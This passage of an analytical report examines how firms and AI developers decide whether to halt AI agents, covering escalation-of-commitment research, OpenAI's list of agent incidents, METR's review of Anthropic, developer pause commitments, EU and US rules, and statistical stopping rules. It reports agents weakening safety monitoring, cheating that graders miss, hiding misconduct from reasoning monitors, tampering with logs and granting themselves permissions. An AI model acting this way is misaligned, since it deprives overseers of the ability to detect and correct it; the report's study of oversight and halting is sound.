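| Automated grader tried to file fraudulent reports | 6 October | No separate step reported |

OpenAI responded to most of these incidents with general measures. It blocked the live internet during training and testing, which removed a permission from every agent in that work. This is a larger step than shutting down one agent, and it may have prevented repeats of several incidents. The missing entries in the last column therefore don't prove that OpenAI ignored those cases.

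The delays in finding incidents are more worrying. The four incidents that OpenAI added in October all happened in June, and the company learned of three of them only in August or September. OpenAI took at least 67 days to find the cryptocurrency payment. During such delays, a developer may be making decisions about its next release. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, when it may not yet have known about every June incident. On 20 October it described two cases in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring.

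Automated grading may have made matters worse. When the agent downloaded the hospital data, the AI model grading its work did not consistently flag this as a problem. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that cheating the grader misses is still rewarded in training, which makes it more likely to happen again. If he is right, more training before the grader is fixed could teach the next model the same fault. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading.

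These 19 cases can't be used to calculate a stop rate, because OpenAI chooses what to publish. Forlini points out that the framework is voluntary. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the company kept quiet about the wiki incident for weeks. OpenAI said it had seen the incident as similar to ones it had already shared, and that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Most firms publish nothing comparable, so a longer list from OpenAI might indicate worse agents or more openness.

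### When the risk is low because the model is limited

In August, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, and days later OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In October, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended (misalignment).

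METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This supports keeping the current models in use, but gives little support for deploying a more capable successor or widening permissions, just as the refund agent's record under a $50 limit was little guide to how it would perform under a $500 limit.

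Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. A sound model always passes the company's tests, and a misaligned one passes 60 per cent of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned is still 0.06 ÷ 0.96, or about 6 per cent, so passing is only weak evidence that the model is sound. If a misaligned model had a 1 per cent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the overall risk would be about 0.06 per cent. If a stronger successor had a 20 per cent chance when misaligned, the overall risk would be 1.25 per cent, 20 times as high, even with the same test results.

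If better tests let only 5 per cent of misaligned models pass, the successor's risk would fall to about 0.1 per cent. These figures are all invented, but they show why a company should ask what its finding of low risk depends on before it expands. METR's judgement doesn't mean that Anthropic's models are misaligned, and a developer that waited for certainty would never release anything. A reasonable response would be to improve the tests before expanding.

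### Written promises to pause

Developers have also written down when they would hold back. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. OpenAI's own leadership decides whether the company has met these conditions.

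GPT-6 Astra tested these rules. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities, which OpenAI describes as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests the resulting slowdown may be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model over such concerns. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after the determination.

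OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives the company's reasons for going ahead. It had isolated Astra more strictly during development, monitored its work and introduced an alignment evaluation that could block internal use. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, OpenAI also reported that Astra's written reasoning was less likely to reveal misconduct to the monitors that read it. The safeguards were real, but four weeks is little time to learn how well they work, and OpenAI stood to profit from the release when it judged them sufficient.

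GPT-6.2 Astra has the same Critical rating for cybersecurity, and OpenAI also rated it High for AI self-improvement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI has therefore responded to these thresholds by adding safeguards and sometimes slowing down, but it has still released the models. It is known to have cancelled only one release over safety in 2026, because of how the model behaved.

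Since April 2025, the framework has also allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have really changed and to announce the adjustment publicly. Critics singled out this clause at the time, as Fortune (2025) reported. The clause has some logic, because a developer that holds back alone may lose customers to a less careful one, but it weakens the commitment just when competition is strongest.

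OpenAI now accepts that the framework needs to change, and in its August statement it promised to extend the rules to cover training as well as deployment. In the same month it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-written summary of news reports. Spreading the work might bring it closer to the people who train models, but it leaves no single team responsible for objecting.

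Anthropic's commitment has changed more. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required it to pause training if its safety measures could not keep up with its models. A February 2026 revision dropped that unilateral promise, and the company argued that pausing alone would help little if rivals continued. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works more like OpenAI's. Before releasing a model that has reached a critical capability level, the company reviews its safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. That version also extended these reviews to some large internal deployments.

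In November 2026 Anthropic announced, in an amended filing for its stock-market listing, that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated research. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Five days earlier METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A threshold based on expected progress can give earlier warning than one that requires an incident, but its value depends on what the company must do after crossing it.

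Anthropic did not treat the threshold as a reason to stop altogether, and it listed its shares nine days later. That month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. OpenAI has also called for international agreement on when development should slow or stop. Rules that applied to every leading developer would remove much of the disadvantage a company faces if it stops alone, but neither proposal is binding yet.

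## Who should decide whether an agent continues?

At OpenAI, the leaders who stand to gain from releasing a model also decide whether its safeguards are good enough. A firm that buys an agent has the same problem when the manager who proposed the agent also decides whether it stays in use. Self-justification theory predicts that this manager will struggle to admit a mistake, and agency theory predicts that the manager may benefit from hiding it. Both support giving the decision to someone else. Prospect theory supports this less, because a successor who counts the money already lost can also keep a failing agent in use.

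### Evidence from troubled IT projects

For *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects* (1999), Keil and Robey interviewed 42 auditors of computer systems about how organisations had rescued or abandoned failing projects. The auditors judged the importance of twelve factors that earlier research had linked to de-escalation, and Keil and Robey found that none of them always turned a project around. In most cases, the change began with a senior manager, an internal auditor or an outside consultant. Organisations then made better use of the resources they had, changed how much they committed, or both.

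This is reasonable evidence that the push to change course usually comes from above or outside the project team. It is weaker evidence for replacing the decision-maker, since a senior manager who steps in may be the one who approved the project. The auditors may also have been more likely to notice or remember changes that auditors caused. The auditors came from a pool of 75 who had volunteered for follow-up interviews after an earlier survey (Keil, 1998, *Blowing the Whistle*).

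Denver airport's baggage system shows the process in more detail. By 1992 the city had realised that it couldn't leave baggage to the individual airlines at an airport twice the size of Manhattan. It hired BAE Automated Systems to build an automated system for the whole site, under a contract of roughly $190m. The airport was due to open in October 1993, but the city postponed the opening four times. The airport opened in February 1995, 16 months late, with a conventional backup system that cost about another $50m.

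*De-Escalating Information Technology Projects* (Montealegre and Keil, 2000) divides the city's change of course into four phases. Keil's 2019 slides, *Identifying and Rescuing Seriously Troubled Projects*, list what moved each phase along. The last column of the table roughly matches the phases to events in Denver.

| Phase | What moved it along | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the problem | Accepting bad news; outside pressure | Repeated delays and a failed public demonstration in spring 1994 |
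| Re-examining the earlier decision | Establishing how large the problem was; redefining it | The city brought in Logplan, a German consultancy, in May 1994 |
| Looking for an alternative | Finding another option and making it respectable; managing impressions | The mayor ordered a backup system in August 1994 |
| Carrying out an exit | Winning over the people affected; loosening the project's hold on the organisation | The airport opened in February 1995 with the backup and a much smaller automated system |

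Denver changed course under the same mayor who was in charge when the city commissioned the system, Wellington Webb, in office since 1991. The city did bring in an outside consultant, who could tell him how bad the problem was and give him grounds for choosing a simpler alternative.

The delay also cost the city about $1m a day, which made the failure hard to overlook. An agent that pays out a few bad refunds a day creates no such pressure, so a firm that wants an outside review of its agent will probably have to schedule one.

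Montealegre and Keil built their four phases from the Denver project itself, so the phases were bound to fit it. A single case can show that a sequence is possible and suggest what drove it, but it can't show that outside reviewers cause organisations to change course, because an organisation may call in a consultant only once it is inclined to stop. Testing this would require comparing similar troubled projects with and without a reviewer, preferably with reviewers assigned at random. The experiment by Barton and colleagues supported using a new decision-maker only under some conditions.

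Keil's slides describe a project whose director had been warned about it and had the authority to act. California's Department of Motor Vehicles set out to replace an old database at an estimated cost of $29m, and continued even after performance problems appeared at 15 months. The head of its data centre told the director, Frank Zolin, that the project was "a turkey". Zolin continued because the department had already committed $35m or $40m, and he later said that he had "probably wasted" $6m to $12m trying to save that investment. Better reporting would not have helped him much, but a reviewer with no stake in the money already committed might have.

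Keil therefore recommends that whoever evaluates a project should have no stake in continuing it. Expertise alone isn't enough, since EuroBank's own IT experts persuaded its steering committee to carry on. According to the slides, an organisation may also enlist experts who are motivated to argue for the project. A supplier that charges for each refund an agent handles has such a stake, as does a consultancy with a contract to roll the agent out. So does any chief executive whose job depends on AI paying off, as many in BCG's survey believed theirs did.

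### Getting a warning to the decider

An independent decider still needs accurate news, so both the mum effect and the deaf effect can make the arrangement fail. Keil's 1998 paper uses the same 42 interviews, about 30 of which included questions about whistle-blowing. In the earlier survey, auditors had mostly agreed that detecting and reporting escalation was part of their job (an average of 4.13 out of 5), but in the interviews many were unwilling to do it. One called reporting career suicide. Another had lost a job after an earlier warning and, with a house and a family to support, would not risk it again.

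Auditors' warnings sometimes worked. One audit manager concluded that a new system could crash the company's core operations and, after thinking about resigning, took the case to the audit director. The board eventually cancelled the project. Other auditors had less success. One wrote report after report until the client thanked them over lunch and told them they were no longer needed. Another had never seen an organisation stop a system because of an internal audit report. Keil doesn't count the successes and failures, so we can't tell from the interviews how often managers heed a warning.

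The auditors found it easier to speak up when they didn't report to the person running the project and when senior managers backed them. One auditor contrasted banks, where large audit departments had real influence, with a smaller company whose audit department was "like a joke". The manager whose warning reached the board thought that acting as "a team player instead of a policeman" had helped. These explanations are plausible, but each rests on a few people's impressions of their own workplaces.

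Nuijten, Keil and colleagues (2019), in *Partners or opponents*, studied what internal auditors did after managers ignored their warnings. They identified three kinds of response, two of which matched the auditor's role as inspector or consultant, and found that these responses affected the auditor's relationship with the manager over time. The way an auditor reacts to an ignored warning may therefore affect whether the manager listens to the next one.

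One of the "inconvenient truths" about status reports in Keil's slides is that auditing a project team more aggressively isn't the answer. The slides describe a cycle of distrust, in which closer checking could plausibly lead a team to hide more. Another inconvenient truth is that putting a senior executive in charge may increase misreporting. Many firms may have this problem with AI, since most of the chief executives BCG surveyed said they made the main decisions on it themselves. An engineer has an obvious reason to soften bad news about an agent the chief executive favours.

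The EU's 2019 whistle-blower directive requires organisations with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, bans retaliation and gives people who report a right to a reply, generally within three months. This should make people more willing to report breaches of the laws it covers. But managers can still disagree with them, and a firm whose agent wastes the firm's own money may not be breaking any law.

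Suppose engineers at the refund shop report 60 per cent of the faults they notice, and the decider acts on 40 per cent of the reports. The shop then acts on 24 per cent of the faults that engineers notice. If better protection for whistle-blowers raises the reporting rate to 90 per cent, the shop acts on 36 per cent. If the shop also moves the decision to somebody who acts on 80 per cent of reports, the figure rises to 72 per cent. Making both changes helps much more than making either alone.

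Outside reviewers have less to fear from the project's boss. In several of the interviews, an external auditor or consultant raised the alarm, and one group told the chief information officer and chief financial officer that it would walk out unless things changed. Outside reviewers still want the client's next contract, though, which limits their independence. A firm can strengthen that independence by having someone outside the project, such as the board's audit committee, hire them and receive their report.

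A reviewer of an agent also has evidence that the auditors of the 1990s mostly lacked, when a team's claims about unfinished software were hard to check. A refund agent leaves a record of each payment, and a reviewer can draw a random sample without asking the team how things are going. This works only if the firm keeps complete logs, which many organisations in the EMA survey couldn't easily produce. Giving the reviewer direct access to the logs may do more to get around the mum effect than status meetings would.

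### Could software decide better?

Software has no career or reputation to protect, so it might seem an ideal reviewer. Herrmann, Kundisch and Rahman (2012), in *Beating Irrationality*, tested part of this idea with records of nearly 7,000 auctions on a German website in 2009 and 2010. Each bid cost a nonrefundable €0.50. In most auctions, losing bidders could still buy the item at a fixed price, less what they had spent on bids. Herrmann and colleagues called such a purchase irrational if even the reduced price was higher than the item's price elsewhere.

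Bidders could bid by hand or have software bid for them. Each extra bid raised the odds of an irrational purchase by about 10 per cent for people who bid by hand and about 5 per cent for people who used the software. After 67 bids, the odds were 533 times as high as with no bids for a manual bidder, and 62 times as high for somebody using the software. Below about 22 bids, however, people who used the software were slightly more likely to make such a purchase.

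The software only placed the bids, and a person then decided whether to buy the item. Herrmann and colleagues think people who had put less time and emotion into the auction were less attached to the item. If so, the study supports having someone other than an agent's builders decide its future, but it offers much less support for letting a machine decide.

The size of the sunk-cost effect is doubtful because every bid also cut the fixed price by €0.50. Somebody who had placed 67 bids would pay €33.50 less than somebody who had placed none, which is a good reason to be more willing to buy. This discount can't explain the gap between manual bidders and software users with the same number of bids, but a difference between the people who chose each method might. Herrmann and colleagues compared each person's behavior across auctions to reduce this problem, but their main estimate still depends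 on 230 people and 240 purchases.

Language models can make the final decision, but they learn from human writing and may have picked up human habits. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran a version of Staw's experiment 2,000 times on OpenAI's o4-mini. When the division the model had chosen did badly, it gave that division an average of $4.65m of the new $20m, whereas Staw's students had given about $13m. It gave $5.18m to a failing division that a predecessor had chosen. The model therefore cut funding in both cases, and cut slightly more when it had made the original choice.

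Barkett and colleagues also tested the model as an adviser to a vice-president. It never endorsed a plan to put more money into a failing division in 500 trials, but it also rejected 94 per cent of plans to reinvest in a recovering one. Its record on the failing division therefore doesn't show that it can tell good reinvestments from bad ones.

In a third test, two copies of the model discussed the investment. They escalated in 99 per cent of trials when they were equals and in 46 per cent when one was in charge and the other advised. Barkett and colleagues also report that one division received an average of 46 per cent of the money in one group and 99 per cent in the other. That would make about 73 per cent overall, but they give 49 per cent. There is a mistake somewhere, so the apparent danger of letting models decide as equals needs another test.

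In the last test, the model played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years. The executive's stock options depended on the division, and the story added a divorce and a child's college fees. On average, the model gave the division 69 per cent of a $50m budget. The study had no comparison group without these pressures, so it can't show how much they mattered. The stock options also gave the executive a selfish reason to fund the division. Still, a firm that wants an impartial reviewer shouldn't tell a model to act as the project's sponsor.

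Later experiments on newer models give mixed results. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, had agents answer questions by searching a small collection of documents. Before the agents started, Xiao and Yu inserted a record of ten searches that led to a dead end, or an equally long record of irrelevant searches. Eight of the nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead end than after the irrelevant searches. The difference was 4 to 17 percentage points for seven of them and 64 points for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next.

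In a separate comparison, Xiao and Yu told the agents either that the earlier work was their own or that another assistant had done it, and found no detectable difference. The models therefore don't seem to have stayed on the wrong path to justify themselves, so describing a project as somebody else's is unlikely to make a language model a better judge of it. A firm could instead show the model only the agent's present results, options and costs. But a good reviewer also needs the record of earlier repairs, so the firm might ask for one judgement with the history and one without it, then have a person look into any disagreement.

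Other tests are inconclusive. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) found no sunk-cost effect in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B under any condition. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) gave models a task on which people tend to stick with goals they should abandon, and most models differed from people in how committed they were to a goal. Models may also behave differently when they recognise the experiment. On a simple visual task, Bose's model never went along with a wrong majority unless the prompt named the famous conformity experiment, in which case it did so in 83 per cent of trials. Passing a textbook sunk-cost test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will judge a real project.

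### An answer that never changed

Some AI models return a choice and a set of probabilities instead of text, so other software can act on them directly. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested one such model, Jev, in the autumn of 2026. They used the story from Arkes and Blumer's questionnaire about a plane that a rival has already beaten, and a rewritten version of it. In all 2,000 responses, Jev chose not to invest, whether or not the company in the story had already spent money.

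Jev always gave the right answer, but the sunk cost still raised the probability it gave to investing. In the original story, that probability was 1 per cent with no earlier spending and between 6 and 7 per cent with it. In the rewritten version, it rose from zero to about 9 per cent.

The difference matters when software acts on a threshold. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request itself at 80 per cent or above and otherwise passes it to a person. A fall from 83 to 77 per cent would send the request to a person, even though the model's preferred answer was the same. Suppose the refund shop automatically switches its agent off if the probability given to continuing is below 5 per cent, and otherwise waits for a manager. With Jev's figures for the original story, an agent that had cost nothing would be switched off at once, while one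 that had cost $3m would keep running until the manager looked at it.

The sunk-cost test used only two stories, and repeating them hundreds of times can't show how Jev would handle others. Jev's answers can change when a problem is rewritten. When asked whether a person was more likely to hold a job or to hold the job and belong to an activist group, it was right all 500 times on the well-known version and wrong all 500 times on a rewritten one. A firm that wants software to help decide whether an agent continues should vary the amount already spent in its own cases and check whether the software's probabilities change, as well as its answers.

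Software can also advise the person who decides. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), by the British behavioural-science company BIT, describes an experiment with 3,793 British and American adults. Participants imagined that they had booked a hotel room for a club meeting and then learned that the local library had a better room for free. People who had paid $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to stay with the hotel than people who had paid a $30 deposit. Among people who had to consult an AI adviser, the gap was 16 points.

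Part of that gap came from a real future cost rather than a sunk one, because the people who had paid $30 still owed the hotel $270. Also, only 70 per cent of the people given the adviser finished attentively, against 94 per cent of the others, and those who stayed may have been more patient. When BIT removed the AI and gave everybody a new sunk-cost problem, people who had used it did no better than the rest. AI advice might help a manager reconsider one decision, but the manager would need it again for the next.

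### When the law requires a stop

An outside authority can make part of the decision for a firm. Chappidi and Singh studied abandoned AI systems and found that legal or regulatory concerns contributed to the abandonment in about 40 per cent of cases, but many of the laws involved were about privacy or discrimination. Newer rules deal directly with stopping a system.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides the duty between providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw,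 disable or recall it, as appropriate.

Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. This is the closest the Act comes to a remedy for the deaf effect, because the duty doesn't depend on proof of harm and a manager who ignores a credible warning may put the firm in breach.

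The firm is still the first to judge whether the risk exists, and its managers may be the people who least want to find it. A national authority can overrule them if it finds that a system breaks the rules, and can order the firm to fix, withdraw or recall the system, usually within 15 working days. But the authority first has to learn about the problem, often from the firm itself.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules on high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until then, a European firm whose recruitment agent misbehaves has no duty under Article 26 to suspend it, although data-protection and discrimination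 law still apply. The refund shop's agent would probably never count as high-risk, so the shop would have to rely on its own rules and on consumer law.

Under a blunter rule, US government agencies must stop using any "high-impact" AI system that doesn't meet certain requirements. The rule comes from M-25-21, a memorandum the White House budget office issued in April 2025, which defines high-impact AI as systems whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, keep people in a position to intervene and give those affected a way to appeal. They had a year to document that they had done so.

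Under this rule, the agency has to show that the system may continue, whereas at most firms somebody has to show that an agent should stop. However, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, in writing, if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical work. That officer is also responsible for promoting AI within the agency, and so has some stake in granting waivers.

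Evidence of compliance comes mostly from the agencies' own documents, including the waivers they have to track and report to the budget office. A waiver shows that an agency knew of a gap and chose to continue. Some waivers will be justified, but they are closer to a record of escalation than anything in the surveys of firms. The records are less useful for finding an agency that neither complied nor asked for a waiver. To check whether the rule works, an auditor would need a list of every high-impact system in use when the deadline passed in April 2026, with what the agency did about each one.

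### Making the firm pay

Liability leaves the decision with the firm but changes the cost of continuing. In the best-known case, Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discounted bereavement fare after travelling. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. It argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024 the tribunal rejected the argument, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

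The principle matters for agents because a firm that could blame its software for mistakes would have no reason to count its customers' losses when deciding whether to keep an agent running. The ruling binds no other court, but Britain's consumer regulator takes the same view.

But the sum was small, and most people don't sue. Suppose the refund shop's agent wrongly refuses 1,000 customers a $60 refund, and 2 per cent of them bring a claim and win. The shop pays back $1,200 and keeps $58,800. Even if each claim costs it another $500 in staff time, it is still $48,800 ahead. Liability encourages a firm to stop only if enough customers notice the mistake and claim, or if a regulator or a group action can recover the losses of those who don't. Britain's regulator can also encourage a firm to stop by fining it, provided the regulator hears about the problem.

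### What independent review costs

An independent reviewer usually knows less about the deployment than the manager. The manager may know that a dozen bad refunds came from one faulty batch of orders, or that the engineers have nearly finished a repair. Denver's consultant had to learn about a system that BAE had spent two years building. If the reviewer's ignorance leads to enough mistakes, a biased but well-informed manager may be the better choice.

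Suppose a group of firms has 100 agents under review. Some would lose $1m each if they continued, and the rest would earn $1m each. The agents' managers would continue 90 per cent of the bad agents and 95 per cent of the good ones. An independent reviewer would continue only 30 per cent of the bad ones, but also only 70 per cent of the good ones, and each review would cost $50,000.

| Agents under review | Managers decide | Reviewer decides |
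|---|---|---|
| 60 bad, 40 good | −$16m | +$5m |
| 20 bad, 80 good | +$58m | +$45m |

With these numbers, the reviewer does better than the manager when more than about 35 of the 100 agents are bad, and worse when fewer are. A firm that sent every agent to an independent reviewer would probably lose money. It would do better to leave routine decisions to the manager and send the reviewer only agents that have already shown a control problem, because the share of bad agents should be much higher in that group.

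Review also takes time, and either running or pausing the agent in the meantime can be expensive. Suppose a shop's refund agent saves $200,000 a month. If it has a 5 per cent monthly chance of a $5m incident, running it during a two-month review will cost the shop $100,000 on average, net of savings. If the chance is 1 per cent, pausing it for those two months will cost $300,000 in expected profit. Keeping it at pilot scale during the review avoids most of both losses. The people who watch the agent every day can make that temporary cut at once, and the independent reviewer can decide later whether to restore the agent's full role.

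A reviewer with no stake in continuing an agent may still have a stake in stopping it. If a reviewer approves an agent and it causes a scandal, everybody will know who approved it. If the reviewer stops a good agent, the firm loses money but nobody sees the loss. Reviewers will therefore tend to stop too many agents, just as managers tend to stop too few.

A firm can check whether a reviewer is too strict more easily with a stopped agent than with a cancelled building or database. After the reviewer stops the refund agent, the shop can keep running it on real requests with its payments switched off and compare its proposed refunds with those the clerks pay. If the stopped agents keep performing well, the reviewer is probably too strict. The shop would be paying to test agents it has decided not to use, so it might run these trials on only a few of the stopped agents, chosen at random.

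## What should trigger a stop, and can it be carried out?

A reviewer and an agent's manager can spend months arguing about whether a dozen bad refunds are too many. They can avoid much of that argument by agreeing in advance on a stopping rule, a condition that halts or narrows a deployment once it is met. The rule helps only if people follow it and the firm is able to stop the agent.

### Do people keep to limits set in advance?

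Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation Strategies*, compared six techniques for getting people to respond to bad news about a losing course of action. The three that worked best were having people write down minimum targets and commit to a change of policy if results fell short, judging people on how they made the decision rather than how it turned out, and making a bad result less threatening. Pala, Vriens and Vennix, in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*, describe all six and note that judging people on the outcome increased their commitment. Asking them to list the advantages and disadvantages of each option did not reduce it.

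The finding about judging people on their decision process looks doubtful. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, a page in an atlas of replications, lists one replication attempt, by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed. They ran two experiments on accountability, the second with a stronger treatment. They did not test minimum targets, so the finding about those still rests on the original study.

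In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) studied senior executives deciding whether to withdraw a failing new product. Neither better information nor asking the executives to write their own stopping rule at launch helped much. Committing them at launch to an already fixed rule worked much better, and bringing in a new decision-maker worked slightly better still.

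*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45 and 100 per cent of the executives in the 1997 study still kept the product, depending on the condition. In the control group, 14 of 41 kept it. All 20 academic experts who saw the same financial information chose to stop. None of the five techniques brought commitment down to the level of the control group.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues then ran a similar experiment with 142 MBA students and middle managers. Participants had figures showing that selling the product's equipment was worth more than continuing, but 68 of the 130 whose answers counted (52 per cent) continued. Their optimism before the launch explained this choice better than whether they had made the launch decision themselves. Optimists can explain away a bad sales figure more easily than a limit they have already accepted, which could be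 why a fixed rule was more effective than better information in the earlier study.

However, *The effects of hurdle rates on the level of escalation of commitment* (2003) reports an experiment with the opposite result on who should set the limit. Managers who set their own hurdle rate, the minimum return a project must offer, escalated significantly less, while a rate set by the organisation had no such effect. The managers' own rates were not easy targets, since they were higher than the average return on the investments they already held. A manager who sets a lenient limit for a favourite agent may not get the same benefit.

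A limit can even encourage people to continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 MBA students a case about a company whose new emission valve had 23.75 per cent of the market after two years. Some students also read that the valve needed at least 25 per cent. Of these students, 73 per cent chose to continue the project, compared with 51 per cent of those given no minimum. In a second study, the valve reached 9.5 per cent, and some students read that the company should end the project if the share was below 10 per cent. Of these, 60 per cent chose to continue, compared with 43 per cent of those without the rule, though this difference could more easily be due to chance than the first.

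Liang argues that people focused on the minimum instead of the company's larger goal, so a near miss looked almost good enough. The effect was strongest among students who hadn't launched the product themselves. In the first study, 69 per cent of them continued when they had the rule, compared with 36 per cent when they didn't. A new decision-maker may therefore do worse with a limit that people feel free to ignore than with no limit.

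One solution is to have software carry out the limit. Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017), in *The causal effect of stop-loss and take-gain orders on the disposition effect*, studied investors' habit of selling winning assets too early and keeping losing ones too long. Letting investors set limits at which their assets sold automatically significantly reduced the habit, but reminding them of their plan when an asset reached a limit did not.

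None of these experiments involved AI agents, and most used imaginary business cases. They give modest support for having the refund shop's manager and reviewer agree on a demanding limit before expansion, then building it into the payment system. The agent would stop at that limit without anyone having to decide that day, and a person could restart it after looking into the cause.

### A stopping rule for the refund agent

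Suppose the shop tolerates one serious unauthorised action per 1,000 tasks, such as a refund to an account that doesn't belong to the customer. It reviews the agent after 2,000 tasks and halts it if it has taken five or more such actions.

An agent at the tolerated rate would take an average of two such actions in 2,000 tasks. For rare, independent events with an average of m, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k events as about e⁻ᵐ × mᵏ ÷ k!. With an average of two, the chance of four or fewer events is about 95 per cent, which leaves about a 5 per cent chance of a false halt.

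| True rate per 1,000 tasks | Expected in 2,000 tasks | Chance of a halt if monitoring sees everything | Chance of a halt if monitoring sees half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (tolerated) | 2 | 5% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 37% | 5% |
| 4 | 8 | 90% | 37% |
| 8 | 16 | almost 100% | 90% |

The rule usually catches an agent at four times the tolerated rate, but it misses one at twice that rate more often than not. A threshold of four would catch more faulty agents, but it would raise the chance of halting an acceptable one from 5 to 14 per cent. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed fault and a needless halt would each do.

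Monitoring matters as much as the threshold. If the shop detects only half of the serious actions, an agent at four times the tolerated rate looks like one at twice the rate, and the chance of a halt falls from 90 to 37 per cent. The shop could estimate how much it misses by planting bad refunds to dummy accounts and counting how many its checks flag. If they flagged half, lowering the threshold to three would raise the chance of halting the faulty agent to 76 per cent, still below the 90 per cent with full detection, and the chance of a false halt would be 8 per cent.

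The shop can also halt the agent at the fifth serious action instead of waiting for the 2,000th task. This causes no extra false halts, because the count can't go down. An agent at four times the tolerated rate would reach its fifth serious action after about 1,250 tasks on average, which would take less than a day at 50,000 requests a month.

An agent that avoids a halt may be good enough to continue at its present scale but not to expand. One with four serious actions in 2,000 tasks passes the review, but its true rate could be as high as 4.6 per 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. By the rule of three, the shop would need about 3,000 tasks with no serious actions to show that the rate is no higher than one in 1,000.

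### Why repeated reviews cause false alarms

At 50,000 requests a month, the shop would complete 25 blocks of 2,000 tasks. An agent at the tolerated rate has a 5.3 per cent chance of a halt in each block, so the chance of at least one halt during the month is 1 − 0.947²⁵, or about 74 per cent. Because an agent that was meeting its target would still be halted in most months, staff would soon learn to restart it without investigating.

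Raising the threshold to eight cuts the chance of a false halt to about 3 per cent a month. An agent at four times the tolerated rate would then have a 55 per cent chance of being halted in any one block and a 91 per cent chance within three blocks, or under four days. More bad refunds would go through in the meantime. If nothing stopped it, the faulty agent would take about 24 serious actions over three blocks, compared with eight in one.

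Watching a running rate causes similar trouble. One serious action in the first 100 tasks is a rate of 10 per 1,000, which looks alarming, but an agent at the tolerated rate has almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one in those tasks. If a manager can halt the agent whenever the rate looks high, the chance of a false alarm will be far higher than the 5 per cent calculated for a single review. The shop should decide how often it will check the rate before it chooses the threshold.

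### When one event is enough

Some actions should halt an agent the first time they occur. An agent that turns off its own logging has damaged the records used to count incidents, so it makes no sense to wait for four more. An agent should also be halted the first time it gives itself new permissions or deletes customer records, because a single repeat could do more harm than weeks of lost service.

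One such event can also be strong evidence that an agent has a hidden fault. Suppose 1 per cent of agents have a fault that makes them tamper with their logs once in 1,000 tasks, while sound agents do so once in a million. Over 2,000 tasks, 86 per cent of the faulty agents would tamper at least once, but only 0.2 per cent of the sound ones would. An agent caught tampering would have about an 81 per cent chance of being faulty.

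The list of such events should be short and specific. If it included anything "suspicious", the shop would halt the agent every week. A brief halt costs less than a long one, so the firm can stop the agent quickly if someone is ready to investigate. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a top-priority alert follows this principle.

### Expanding by stages

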